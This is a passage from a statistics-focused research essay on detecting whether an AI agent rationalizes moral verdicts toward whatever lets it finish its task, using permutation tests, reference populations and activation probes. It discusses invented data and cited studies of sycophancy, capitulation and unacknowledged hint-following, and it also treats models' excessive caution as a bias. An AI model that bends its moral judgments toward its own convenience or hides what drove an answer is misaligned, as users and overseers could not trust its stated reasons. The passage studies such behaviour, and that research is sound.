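2. Choose a statistic, such as net drift (moves toward the convenient verdict minus moves away from it), and calculate it for the real data.
3. Toss a fair coin for each case and swap its labels on heads.
4. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat the tossing $m$ times, for example 9,999.
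5. Count the shuffles, $b$, whose statistic is at least as far from zero as the real one, and calculate

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

If $b$ of $m$ random shuffles give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. The added ones count the real data as one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that the common shortcut $b/m$ makes p-values too small and can give zero, which is impossible for a test that goes through every arrangement.

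*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning inside language models, compares a pair of internal directions with 100 random pairs and reports p < 0.0001. But 100 random draws cannot give a p-value below 1/101, or about 0.01. The real pair fell at the 8th percentile of the random ones, so the one-sided p-value should be about 0.09.

### What each baseline allows

| Baseline | Labels to swap within a case | What the swap assumes |
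|---|---|---|
| No predictable direction | First and second verdict | Moves toward and away from "permissible" are equally likely |
| The model's own variation | Challenged replay and control replay | The challenge made no difference |
| Equal response | Push toward A and push toward B, with each answer recoded as following the push or not | The model follows both pushes equally often |
| The human pattern | Model and person | The model revises like someone from the comparison group |

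Swapping the first and second verdicts reverses the direction of a revision and leaves an unchanged verdict unchanged. In the invented data, the 140 unchanged verdicts therefore drop out, and each of the 60 revisions becomes a coin toss. No simulation is necessary, because the chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=40}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\frac{1}{2^{60}} \approx 0.013.$$

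This is the sign test, which for paired yes-or-no answers is the same as an exact McNemar test. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies McNemar's test to models that grade answers, comparing how many judgments a planted bias turned from right to wrong with how many it turned from wrong to right.

The researcher had selected the dilemmas by their first verdicts, which makes the first and second verdicts unexchangeable, so the result is not good evidence of drift. In the reruns without a challenge, 42 of the 60 changes went toward "permissible", slightly more than the 40 in this result. Even in an unselected sample, swapping the verdicts requires a stronger assumption than the martingale property, which restricts only the average change in belief.

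Swapping the challenged and control replays avoids the selection problem. Net drift was 20 after "are you sure?" and 16 in the control. Only dilemmas on which the two replays differ affect the test. The totals don't show how many of these dilemmas there are, but there must be at least 20, which gives a p-value of 0.50. If there are more, the p-value is higher, so drift was not clearly greater after the question than in the control.

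The same swap can lead to a different conclusion when the test uses a different statistic, such as the number of reversals. The agent reversed 60 verdicts after the question and 40 in the control. If the two replays of a dilemma are otherwise unrelated, the p-value for this difference is about 0.025. So there is some evidence that the question makes the agent more likely to reverse its verdicts, but none that it pushes the agent toward permission.

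For opposite pushes, recoding is enough only if the model starts out undecided. The asymmetry that Blandfort and colleagues use can be rewritten as

$$\text{Asym}(A,B) = \log r_B(B) - \log r_A(A) - 2\log r_0(B),$$

and the swap compares only the first two terms. A model that already leans toward B will follow a push toward B more often, even if both pushes shift its log odds equally. Blandfort and colleagues therefore estimate all three terms and use a Wald test, which divides the asymmetry by its standard error. The invented study could not use the swap anyway, because each dilemma came with only one of its two arguments.

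The net drift is 20 for the agent and 10 for people. A permutation test that swaps agent and person within each dilemma could give a p-value anywhere from 0.04 to 0.37, depending on how often the two revised the same cases. To calculate it, the researcher would need the paired records, which a design like Pohl and colleagues' provides by matching each person with a simulated counterpart.

The agent also counts as only one respondent. If people differ in how readily they revise their verdicts, the respondent is the right unit to shuffle. The researcher could have every person judge all the dilemmas and then rank the agent's drift among theirs. With 19 people, the lowest possible one-sided p-value would be 1/20, however many dilemmas they judged.

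With anchored items, the researcher can also shuffle the experts' answers among items with the same first verdict, to test whether the revisions are related to those answers at all. In the invented data, the agent made 18 corrections, while shuffling would give 10 on average (p < 0.001).

### Revisions that move together

The coin tosses also have to be independent. Researchers often produce dilemmas by filling a few templates with different names and details, and a model may respond to every version of a template in the same way. Suppose the 60 invented revisions came from 12 templates, five from each, and that each template's revisions all went the same way. Then the revisions went toward "permissible" for 8 templates and away from it for 4. With one coin toss per template, the p-value rises from 0.013 to 0.39. For it to fall below 0.05, the revisions would have to go the same way for at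 least 10 of the 12 templates.

Versions of a template usually agree only in part. A common correction, given in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), divides the number of observations by the design effect,

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is here the average number of observations per template and $\rho$ is how strongly they are correlated. With five revisions per template and $\rho = 0.2$, the 60 revisions are worth about 33 independent ones. In Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, 8,830 responses came from only 350 prompts. If responses to the same prompt were correlated at 0.2 there too, they would be worth only about 1,500 independent ones.

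A permutation test can account for related observations by grouping them into what *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls exchangeability blocks. If both labels occur within every block, the researcher can shuffle within blocks. If the observations in a block vary together, she should swap whole blocks. *Multi-level block permutation* extends this to nested groups, such as rewordings within templates.

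The choice of unit has changed published conclusions. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) measured a small model's gains over successive rounds of training on an 889-item exam. Its planned sign test treated every item as independent, but the items came from 25 templates. With templates as the units, the third round of training produced a clear gain in only one of four runs.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured how badly an ordinary sign test can fail. They had ten models from the Mistral-3 and Qwen-3 families play shoppers with different ages, incomes and occupations. Each shopper read remarks from a customer who wanted to buy sneakers and said whether it would be interested in the product. They divided 50 rewordings of the remark into two halves and tested whether shoppers preferred one half. Both halves were about sneakers, so a correct test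 should report a preference in at most about 5% of samples.

With 50 shoppers and ten rewordings, the sign test indicated a preference in 31 to 71% of samples, depending on the model and excluding the smallest model, which always answered yes. In larger designs the rate passed 80%. The sign test treats shoppers as independent, but a wording that appeals to one of a model's simulated shoppers tends to appeal to the others. Helm and Priebe's permutation test first averages over shoppers and then randomly flips the sign of each rewording's difference. It indicated a preference in 2 to 8% of the same samples.

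Their results with only five rewordings are harder to interpret. Five differences have $2^5 = 32$ sign patterns, so an exact two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, and the permutation test should never reject at the 5% level. Yet it sometimes did. Their published algorithm estimates the p-value from random flips without the add-one correction, so the estimate can fall below 0.0625 by chance. This omission doesn't affect the failure of the sign test or the permutation results with ten rewordings.

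Adding rewordings also helps more than repeating each one. When the models compared sneakers with boots, a test with five rewordings detected Mistral-3-14B's preference in 49% of samples, whether each shopper saw each rewording 5 or 20 times. With twenty rewordings, seen five times each, the test detected it in every sample. This suggests that studies of moral revisions should add new dilemmas and wordings before adding reruns.

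Clustered standard errors are an alternative but are unreliable when there are few clusters. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests that treat each model as a cluster reject a true null hypothesis 8 to 12% of the time with panels of 11 to 20 models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against using large-sample formulas on small or clustered benchmarks.

### Edits that should not matter

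Researchers can also compare a meaningful change to a prompt with changes that should have no effect. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave eleven models short cases about decisions such as loans and criminal sentences in *When Names Change Verdicts*. They swapped a name, a credential or a positive description for its counterpart, and compared each targeted swap with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. The labels "targeted" and "random" are exchangeable if the model reacts to a new name no more than to any other edit.

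Basu and Chakraborty count a win when the targeted swap flips the decision more often than the random edits do on average, and they require wins in over 55% of cases. But a case can be a win only if the targeted swap flips the decision, so the share of wins cannot exceed the flip rate. When results are pooled over models, the highest flip rate in any area was 22.6%, so no area could meet the criterion.

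The researcher would do better to rank the number of flips from the targeted swaps among the numbers from the 20 sets of random edits. Under the add-one rule, the lowest possible p-value would then be 1/21, or about 0.048. Random substitutions can also change a decision by garbling the sentence, which would hide a real effect of the names.

Rewordings that keep the meaning are a closer comparison, but even those can produce real differences in a model's answers. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. The answer was yes 87.0% of the time, and 94.8% of the time when the question had full stops after his initials. With 168,700 answers to each version, the p-value was practically zero, although no user would care about the difference.

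Their solution is a composite null, a baseline that covers a whole set of harmless wordings. If $\hat p'$ is the share of "yes" answers to the tested question and $\hat p_j$ the share for harmless wording $j$, the statistic is

$$T = \min_j |\hat p_j - \hat p'|.$$

The test rejects the null hypothesis only if the new question differs enough from every harmless one. For moral revisions, a challenge would have to move verdicts beyond the range that rewording alone produces.

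This standard is hard for a challenge to meet, and it is lenient toward erratic models because their verdicts already vary widely. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models as agents in three dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval. Rewording a dilemma moved the verdict rate by more than 50 percentage points in eight of the nine models, and by up to 99. Almost no challenge could move such a model's verdict rate outside the range that rewording alone produces.

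Libert and colleagues also correct for noise with a formula instead of a shuffle. They raised the stakes of each dilemma in five steps and asked whether the verdict rate moved steadily in one direction or turned back. Let $T$ be the total movement between neighbouring steps and $N$ the net movement from the first step to the last. If the true rate never changed, chance alone would still produce an average excess of

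$$E[T-N] = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\sigma_{j+1}^2}-\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_5^2}\right],$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the sampling variance at step $j$. With their 500 runs per step and a rate near one half, this comes to about 7.6 percentage points. Libert and colleagues subtract it from $T$ before dividing $N$ by the result, and treat any path with less excess than this as steady. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9, where 1 means no turning back.

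The formula is quick to apply, but it only subtracts an average and gives no p-value. It also allows only for chance variation between runs. If a rewording matters more at one step than at another, the path will bend for reasons unrelated to the stakes. Shuffling the five step labels within each rewording would keep the rewordings separate and give a p-value for the hypothesis that the stakes make no difference.

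### How many cases a test needs

Flip rates are an insensitive way to look for a shift in verdicts. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show this for medical agents whose patients differ only in a demographic description. If the description changes the probability of some action by $\delta$, the expected flip rate between two runs is

$$d = \tfrac12(f_0 + f_1) + \delta^2,$$

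where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the noise floors under the two descriptions. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the average floor is 25% and the expected flip rate is 26%. So a real shift of ten percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate. Basu and Chakraborty infer from flip rates below a 5% noise baseline that protections against demographic bias are working, but shifts of this size could escape such a comparison.

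A signed test does better because it uses the direction of each change. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated an exact McNemar test with one run per description, using disagreement rates they had measured in a real agent.

| Cases | Rejections with no shift | Every case shifts by +10 points | Half shift by +10, half by −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
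| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

The false-alarm rates are below 5% because an exact test on small counts can produce only a few p-values, and the largest one under the cutoff may be well under it. With 50 or 100 cases, the test would usually miss a uniform shift of ten points. The invented agent revises more often, which makes a shift easier to detect. But if 60% of its revisions truly went toward "permissible", the researcher would still need about 200 revisions, or about 670 dilemmas, for an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance.

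The last column shows a different problem, which adding more cases barely reduces. A challenge that makes a model more permissive about lies and stricter about theft could produce no net drift. Running each case repeatedly can reveal these opposing changes. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked successive GPT models 900 questions 50 times each. On instruction-following questions, accuracy fell by only 2.0 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but answers reliably improved on 10.7% of the questions and reliably got worse on 13.3%. When Xu and Wu shuffled the two models' answers within each question and repeated their whole classification 1,000 times, at least 95% of the repetitions produced no false changes.

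### Many tests and a direction fixed in advance

A researcher who tests eleven unbiased models separately at the 5% level has a 43% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If the invented agent were one of ten tested, its p-value of 0.013 would become about 0.13. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it declares significant. This correction removed over a quarter of the significant asymmetries that Blandfort and colleagues found in undecided models on the stereotype benchmark, but hardly any in the life-saving task. The model-comparison library *evalci* (2026) corrects over every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

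The add-one rule also matters more when p-values are corrected for multiple testing. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none with any effect, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. The shortcut $b/m$ would give about 30 of them a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction would change.

When many tests share the same cases, a permutation test can correct for the number of tests. The researcher repeatedly makes the same swaps for every model and records the largest drift in any model each time. An observed drift must then exceed 95% of these maxima to count as significant. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used this method to search up to 1,920 positions inside a model for signs that it was about to give up a right answer. They shuffled outcomes only within each question, so that a question's difficulty could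 not be mistaken for a sign of capitulation.

Researchers also have to decide which verdict counts as convenient before anyone sees the revisions. Picking the direction afterwards and then running a one-sided test doubles the false-alarm rate, from 5% to 10%. Deciding afterwards for each dilemma separately can raise the rate much further, because almost any verdict can be described as serving somebody, so all 60 revisions could be labelled "convenient".

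A prediction made in advance is informative because it can fail. Before collecting data, Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that users' objections would cause more flips from right answers to wrong ones than recoveries from wrong to right at every model size. The ratio of flips to recoveries fell from 5.0 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.7 in the largest, so the prediction was wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues also state in advance that their test should find less pain relief for Black patients than for white patients, as studies of human care have, and that they will question the test if it does not.

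### Why a small p-value does not name the cause

A small p-value is evidence against the combined assumptions behind a swap. Swapping first and second verdicts assumes that the agent had no leaning, but also that the researcher did not select cases by first verdict, that the agent held both kinds of verdict equally firmly, and that its first answers were not mostly errors in one direction. We cannot tell from the p-value of 0.013 which of these assumptions failed. The p-value of at least 0.50 from swapping the challenge and control does not contradict this result, because that swap does not affect any drift that the two replays share.

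To test whether convenience causes the drift toward "permissible", the researcher has to shuffle the labels that mark which verdict is convenient. She could toss a coin for each dilemma to decide which verdict benefits the agent, then compare the drift in the two groups. Because chance alone assigned the labels, she can shuffle them without assuming anything about how an unbiased agent revises. A small p-value would then be evidence that the agent's interest changed its verdicts. It would not show whether the agent's stated reasons influenced its verdicts, and therefore whether the agent was rationalizing.

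## How the reference population changes a finding of rationalization

When a researcher compares a model's revisions with those of other reasoners, the choice of reasoners can determine the result, because the same drift may be ordinary in one reference population and extreme in another.

### The invented agent beside two groups of people

Suppose the researcher in the invented example recruits two new groups of people whose first verdicts match the agent's. She pays one group only for finishing the task, which requires a verdict of "permissible", and pays the other group the same amount whatever they decide. Then she asks everyone "are you sure?" (The figures for people are new and replace those in the earlier human comparison.)

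| Verdicts that changed (invented data) | First verdict "impermissible" (of 100) | First verdict "permissible" (of 100) | Net drift toward "permissible" | Agent's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40 | 20 | 20 | |
| People with a stake | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| People without a stake | 15 | 15 | 0 | 20 |

The agent looks biased compared with the disinterested people, with an excess of 20, but ordinary compared with the interested people, with an excess of zero. If all the answers are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 4 to 36 for the first excess and −16 to 16 for the second. The excess of zero also depends on the measure. Two thirds of the agent's revisions went toward "permissible", compared with three quarters of the interested people's, so the agent is less biased than they are by that measure.

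To see what an excess can mean, write each drift as $D = R + B$, where $R$ is the part that good reasons justify and $B$ is the part that comes from bias. Then

$$D_{\text{agent}} - D_{\text{ref}} = (R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{ref}}) + (B_{\text{agent}} - B_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the agent and the reference group respond equally well to reasons, an excess of zero means that both are equally biased, not that both are unbiased. The payment seems to have moved the interested people by 20 verdicts, so an agent that matches them may have a bias of the same size. An excess over the disinterested people is also ambiguous, because the agent may be more biased than they are or may have noticed good reasons that they missed.

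Even the effect of the payment is uncertain in this design. Someone who says "impermissible" despite losing money for saying so may be unusually scrupulous, so selecting people by first verdict can leave different kinds of people in the two groups. The researcher could avoid this by collecting all the first verdicts before announcing the payment, then assigning it at random.

Equal drift can also have different causes. People may look for excuses partly to protect their self-image, while a model might not. Hua (2026) has registered a study of this question in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, using a game in which players can avoid learning how their choice affects someone else.

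### What each comparison assumes

| Reference population | What the comparison assumes | The error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people with a stake | The pull of self-interest is acceptable if it is normal | Excusing a bias that the model shares with them |
| Lay people without a stake | Someone with nothing to gain understands the case as well as someone involved | Treating an insider's good reasons as bias |
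| Moral philosophers | Training in ethics makes revisions more reliable | Treating the profession's own biases as correct |
| People from another culture | Their values apply to the case | Mistaking a difference in values for bias |
| Other models | Their training did not produce the same bias | Excusing a bias common to the whole industry |
| The same model before preference training | The bias came from that training | Excusing biases learned from human text, or treating improvements as bias |
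| An idealized reasoner | The researcher knows what the reasons support | Building the researcher's own moral views into the standard |

For a question about self-interest, disinterested people are the best human reference because they lack the suspected motive. They should also know everything about the case that the agent knows.

The reference population's culture also affects the finding. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants were nearly all British, and other studies have used mostly Europeans or a sample of Americans. Suppose people in one country think a duty to one's brother outweighs a minor rule, and people in another do not. A model trained mostly on text from the first country will drift toward permission relative to people in the second, even if neither group is rationalizing.

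An idealized reasoner has no culture or stake, but it is hypothetical, so the researcher has to specify what it would conclude from each consideration. People disagree about those conclusions when a dilemma is contested. She can avoid specifying them by requiring only that the reasoner's beliefs not drift predictably, but then the calibration objection to the martingale property applies.

### Whether philosophers are a better standard

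Moral philosophers have practice in judging cases and looking for inconsistencies. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not sample them, and acknowledge that philosophers' judgments may be more stable than other people's. Experiments on framing and order effects give this idea little support.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics from other fields. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. A safe program would save 200 of them for certain, while a risky one has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. When such options were described in terms of deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky program, compared with 32% when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics,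 the figures were 83% and 43%.

Participants also judged two ways of stopping a runaway boxcar that would otherwise kill five people: diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person, and pushing a hiker in front of it. Among all participants, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they saw the diversion first, and 45% did so when they saw the push first. Philosophers, even those who specialized in ethics or said they already had a stable opinion, were about as susceptible to this order effect as everyone else. Half the participants were told to consider opposing arguments and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This didn't reduce either effect.

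The philosophers' general principles also shifted. Some participants saw a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, while others saw one in which the victim is pushed. Afterwards, 32% of the philosophers who had seen the lever version said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen the push. The other academics showed no detectable shift. A philosopher who changes a principle to fit a verdict may be reasoning carefully or may be justifying a verdict reached some other way.

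Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested philosophers and lay people on five framing effects. Across the five scenarios, framing affected both groups, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. The wording of the question, which mentioned either saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, had a significant effect only on lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann call this a genuine advantage for philosophers, but an effect that is significant in one group and not in the other does not establish that the groups differ.

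Neither experiment gave participants a stake in the verdict, so philosophers might still be better than other people at resisting a convenient answer. But a researcher can't assume that philosophers revise their verdicts without bias just because they are experts.

### Agreement on verdicts and on what changes them

A researcher might choose a reference group because its first verdicts resemble the model's. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer tested whether those who agree on first verdicts also change them in response to the same considerations. Their data set, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, with up to three variations of each. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The consequentialist variation adds that the killing could prevent further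 crimes, the emotional variation describes terrified screams, and the relational variation makes the hostages the reader's family.

In November 2025, Sauter and Schirmer ran 22 models 60 times on each version. They measured the change in the probability of choosing the option that breaks the rule:

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{variation}) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{base case}).$$

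Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist variation affected them most on average. In a survey of 132 people using 20 of the dilemmas, the relational variation had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by the emotional (10.5) and the consequentialist (8.3).

The table shows the best-aligned model from each provider. Agreement is the share of the 20 base dilemmas on which the model's and the people's verdicts fell into the same category (break the rule, keep it, or no clear preference). The correlations are between the model's shifts and people's shifts across the dilemmas.

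| Model | Agreement on base cases | Consequentialist shifts | Emotional shifts | Relational shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

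OpenHermes agreed with people least on the base cases, but its consequentialist and emotional shifts were the most similar to theirs. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can share people's verdicts without sharing their sensitivities. That is plausible, but the human data are too limited to establish it for particular models. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to differ significantly from zero, and only three of these 18 correlations do.

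Each participant also saw only one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. When opinion is divided, the human shift on a single dilemma therefore has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Noise of that size would lower the correlations even for a model that responded exactly as people do.

The survey compared groups of people who saw different versions, so nobody revised a verdict. Because every variation was meant to make breaking the rule more attractive, a shift in that direction is not evidence of bias. Whether the shift is justified depends partly on one's ethics. Many people think they owe more to their own family than to strangers, but a strict impartialist would call the relational shift a bias. Using people as the reference makes their partiality part of the baseline.

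### What an average hides

Human baselines are usually averages. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard that compared the predictions of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too favourably and bad acts too harshly. A correlation misses this exaggeration because it mainly reflects whether the situations are ranked in the same order.

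One model used only 9 different scores and the other 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. The university's summary presents this as a sign that the models miss distinctions people make. That may be true, but averaging produces fractions even if each person uses only a few round numbers, so some of the contrast comes from comparing averages with a model's scores.

Averages also don't show how much people differ from one another. Suppose many disinterested people each judge all 200 invented dilemmas, and their net drifts average zero with a standard deviation of 15 verdicts. The agent's drift of 20 verdicts toward "permissible" would then differ clearly from the average person's, but if the drifts follow a normal curve, about 9% of these people would drift at least that far in the same direction.

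### Other models and the model before preference training

Other models are cheap to test, but companies train them in similar ways, so they may share a bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two biases of this kind. They first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did (omission bias). In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, most models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

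404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that on dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. It also reports that on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. The models were more altruistic than people overall, but by these figures the difference came from cases where helping required no action.

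These biases would look normal if the reference group consisted of other models. They can also distort a test of whether a model favors convenient verdicts. When an agent has to act to finish its task, omission bias works against the convenient verdict and may hide a pull toward it. When the agent can finish by leaving something alone, omission bias may look like self-interest. Researchers should therefore include both kinds of case.

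Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments are unsound because the presentation of the options confounded the results.

Comparing a model with its own earlier version can help locate the source of a bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a fourth study in which Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version with no fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

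Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models for use as chatbots. They compared versions of one model family, and the chatbot version had learned from both example answers and preferences, so either step could have caused the biases.

The earlier version is not a neutral standard for revisions, however, because it learned from text written by people who sometimes rationalize, and it may do the same. It may also revise more often simply because its answers are less firm. Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining makes a model's answers much firmer.

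### From drift to rationalization

If the agent's verdicts drift further toward permission than those of any reasonable reference group, its revisions are unusual in that direction. This doesn't establish rationalization, which is a claim about what caused the revisions.

If the agent is rationalizing, its drift should depend on who benefits. The researcher can check this by making the opposite verdict the convenient one. She should then check whether the agent's stated reasons affect its verdict. If it permits deleting a file because the owner has a backup, she can remove the backup from the case and ask again.

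In the invented data, for example, the agent moves to "permissible" in 40 cases. Suppose 36 of these end in "permissible" again when she replays them unchanged, 34 when she makes the stated reason false, and 22 when she removes the benefit to the agent. Removing the benefit changes 14 more verdicts than an unchanged replay does, while making the reason false changes only 2 more. We would expect this pattern from rationalization. If the 34 and 22 were swapped, the agent would seem to have revised for the reasons it gave.

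The pattern is still not conclusive, because the agent may have had other good reasons that it didn't mention, and finishing the task may do some good that counts morally. But the replays provide evidence that we can't get from written explanations, such as the traces Kim and Flanigan classified.

Signs that the model had settled on its verdict before it began to reason would strengthen the case for rationalization. Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for similar signs in an experiment with hints. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer inserted as if the model had already given it, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct. They excluded cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint. They then trained probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted option. The probes used only the activations from just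 before the first word of reasoning, and were tested on questions not used in training.

They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing gives 50%, and the probes scored 65 to 82% across the models, tests and types of hint. On the narrower task of separating motivated answers from answers the model would have given anyway, the probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano after it read the full reasoning.

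Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint favoured. For Qwen-3-8B, on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, one probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy then fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose again to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer, even though the hint never appears in its reasoning.

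These results do not show that the answer was fixed in advance. A probe might predict a switch because the activations reflect uncertainty about the question, in which case the reasoning could still decide the answer. The hint also stays in the prompt throughout, and the probes could often identify it at the end even when the model had rejected it. A stronger test would be to alter the activations the probe relies on and check whether the answer changes. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave that causal question to future work.

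The probes are also too inaccurate to judge single answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are motivated, and the researcher sets a probe to flag 10% of the other 800, or 80 answers. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUC of 82% will flag about 100 of the motivated answers, so 44% of its flags will be false alarms. With an AUC of 65%, it will flag about 46 of them, and 63% of its flags will be false alarms.

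A researcher could adapt the method to moral dilemmas by running each dilemma with and without a benefit to the agent, and labeling a revision as motivated if it occurs only with the benefit. The researcher could then train a probe on these labels to test whether motivated revisions can be predicted before the model starts reasoning.

### The case for reasonable reconsideration

A model may revise its verdicts further toward permission than disinterested people do because it had more errors to correct, especially if chatbot training gives models a strong preference for inaction, as Cheung and colleagues' results suggest. Disinterested people who gave the same first verdicts may have fewer errors to correct, because they may have called an act impermissible after real thought, while the model did so out of excessive caution.

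The agent may also know more than the reference population does. If it has spent hours on a task, it may have learned that other people depend on the result, which someone reading a short description could easily overlook. In the equation above, both explanations make $R_{\text{agent}}$ larger than $R_{\text{ref}}$.

Researchers have disagreed in the same way about order effects in human judgment. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, participants rated the badness of diverting the boxcar at an average of 3.2 out of 7 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman treat this as a bias, although they acknowledge that it might be rational on some reading. Kumar and Campbell cite the same line of research as evidence that people change their moral opinions to make them consistent. *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves* disputes that use of it. We can't tell from the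 ratings whether someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker judges the diversion more harshly in order to treat similar cases alike or merely because the previous question influenced them.

An over-cautious agent should drift toward action even when acting doesn't benefit it, while a rationalizing agent should drift toward whichever verdict benefits it. If the invented agent's net drift toward "permissible" fell from 20 to 12 when the researcher made "impermissible" the convenient verdict, convenience would account for only 4 of the original 20, and a general lean toward permission would account for the other 16.

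An agent might correct its excessive caution when permitting an action lets it finish a task, but leave equally excessive prohibitions in place when it has nothing to gain from lifting them. Each revision would be an improvement, and there might be nothing wrong with the argument for any of them, but the agent would be biased in which verdicts it reconsidered.
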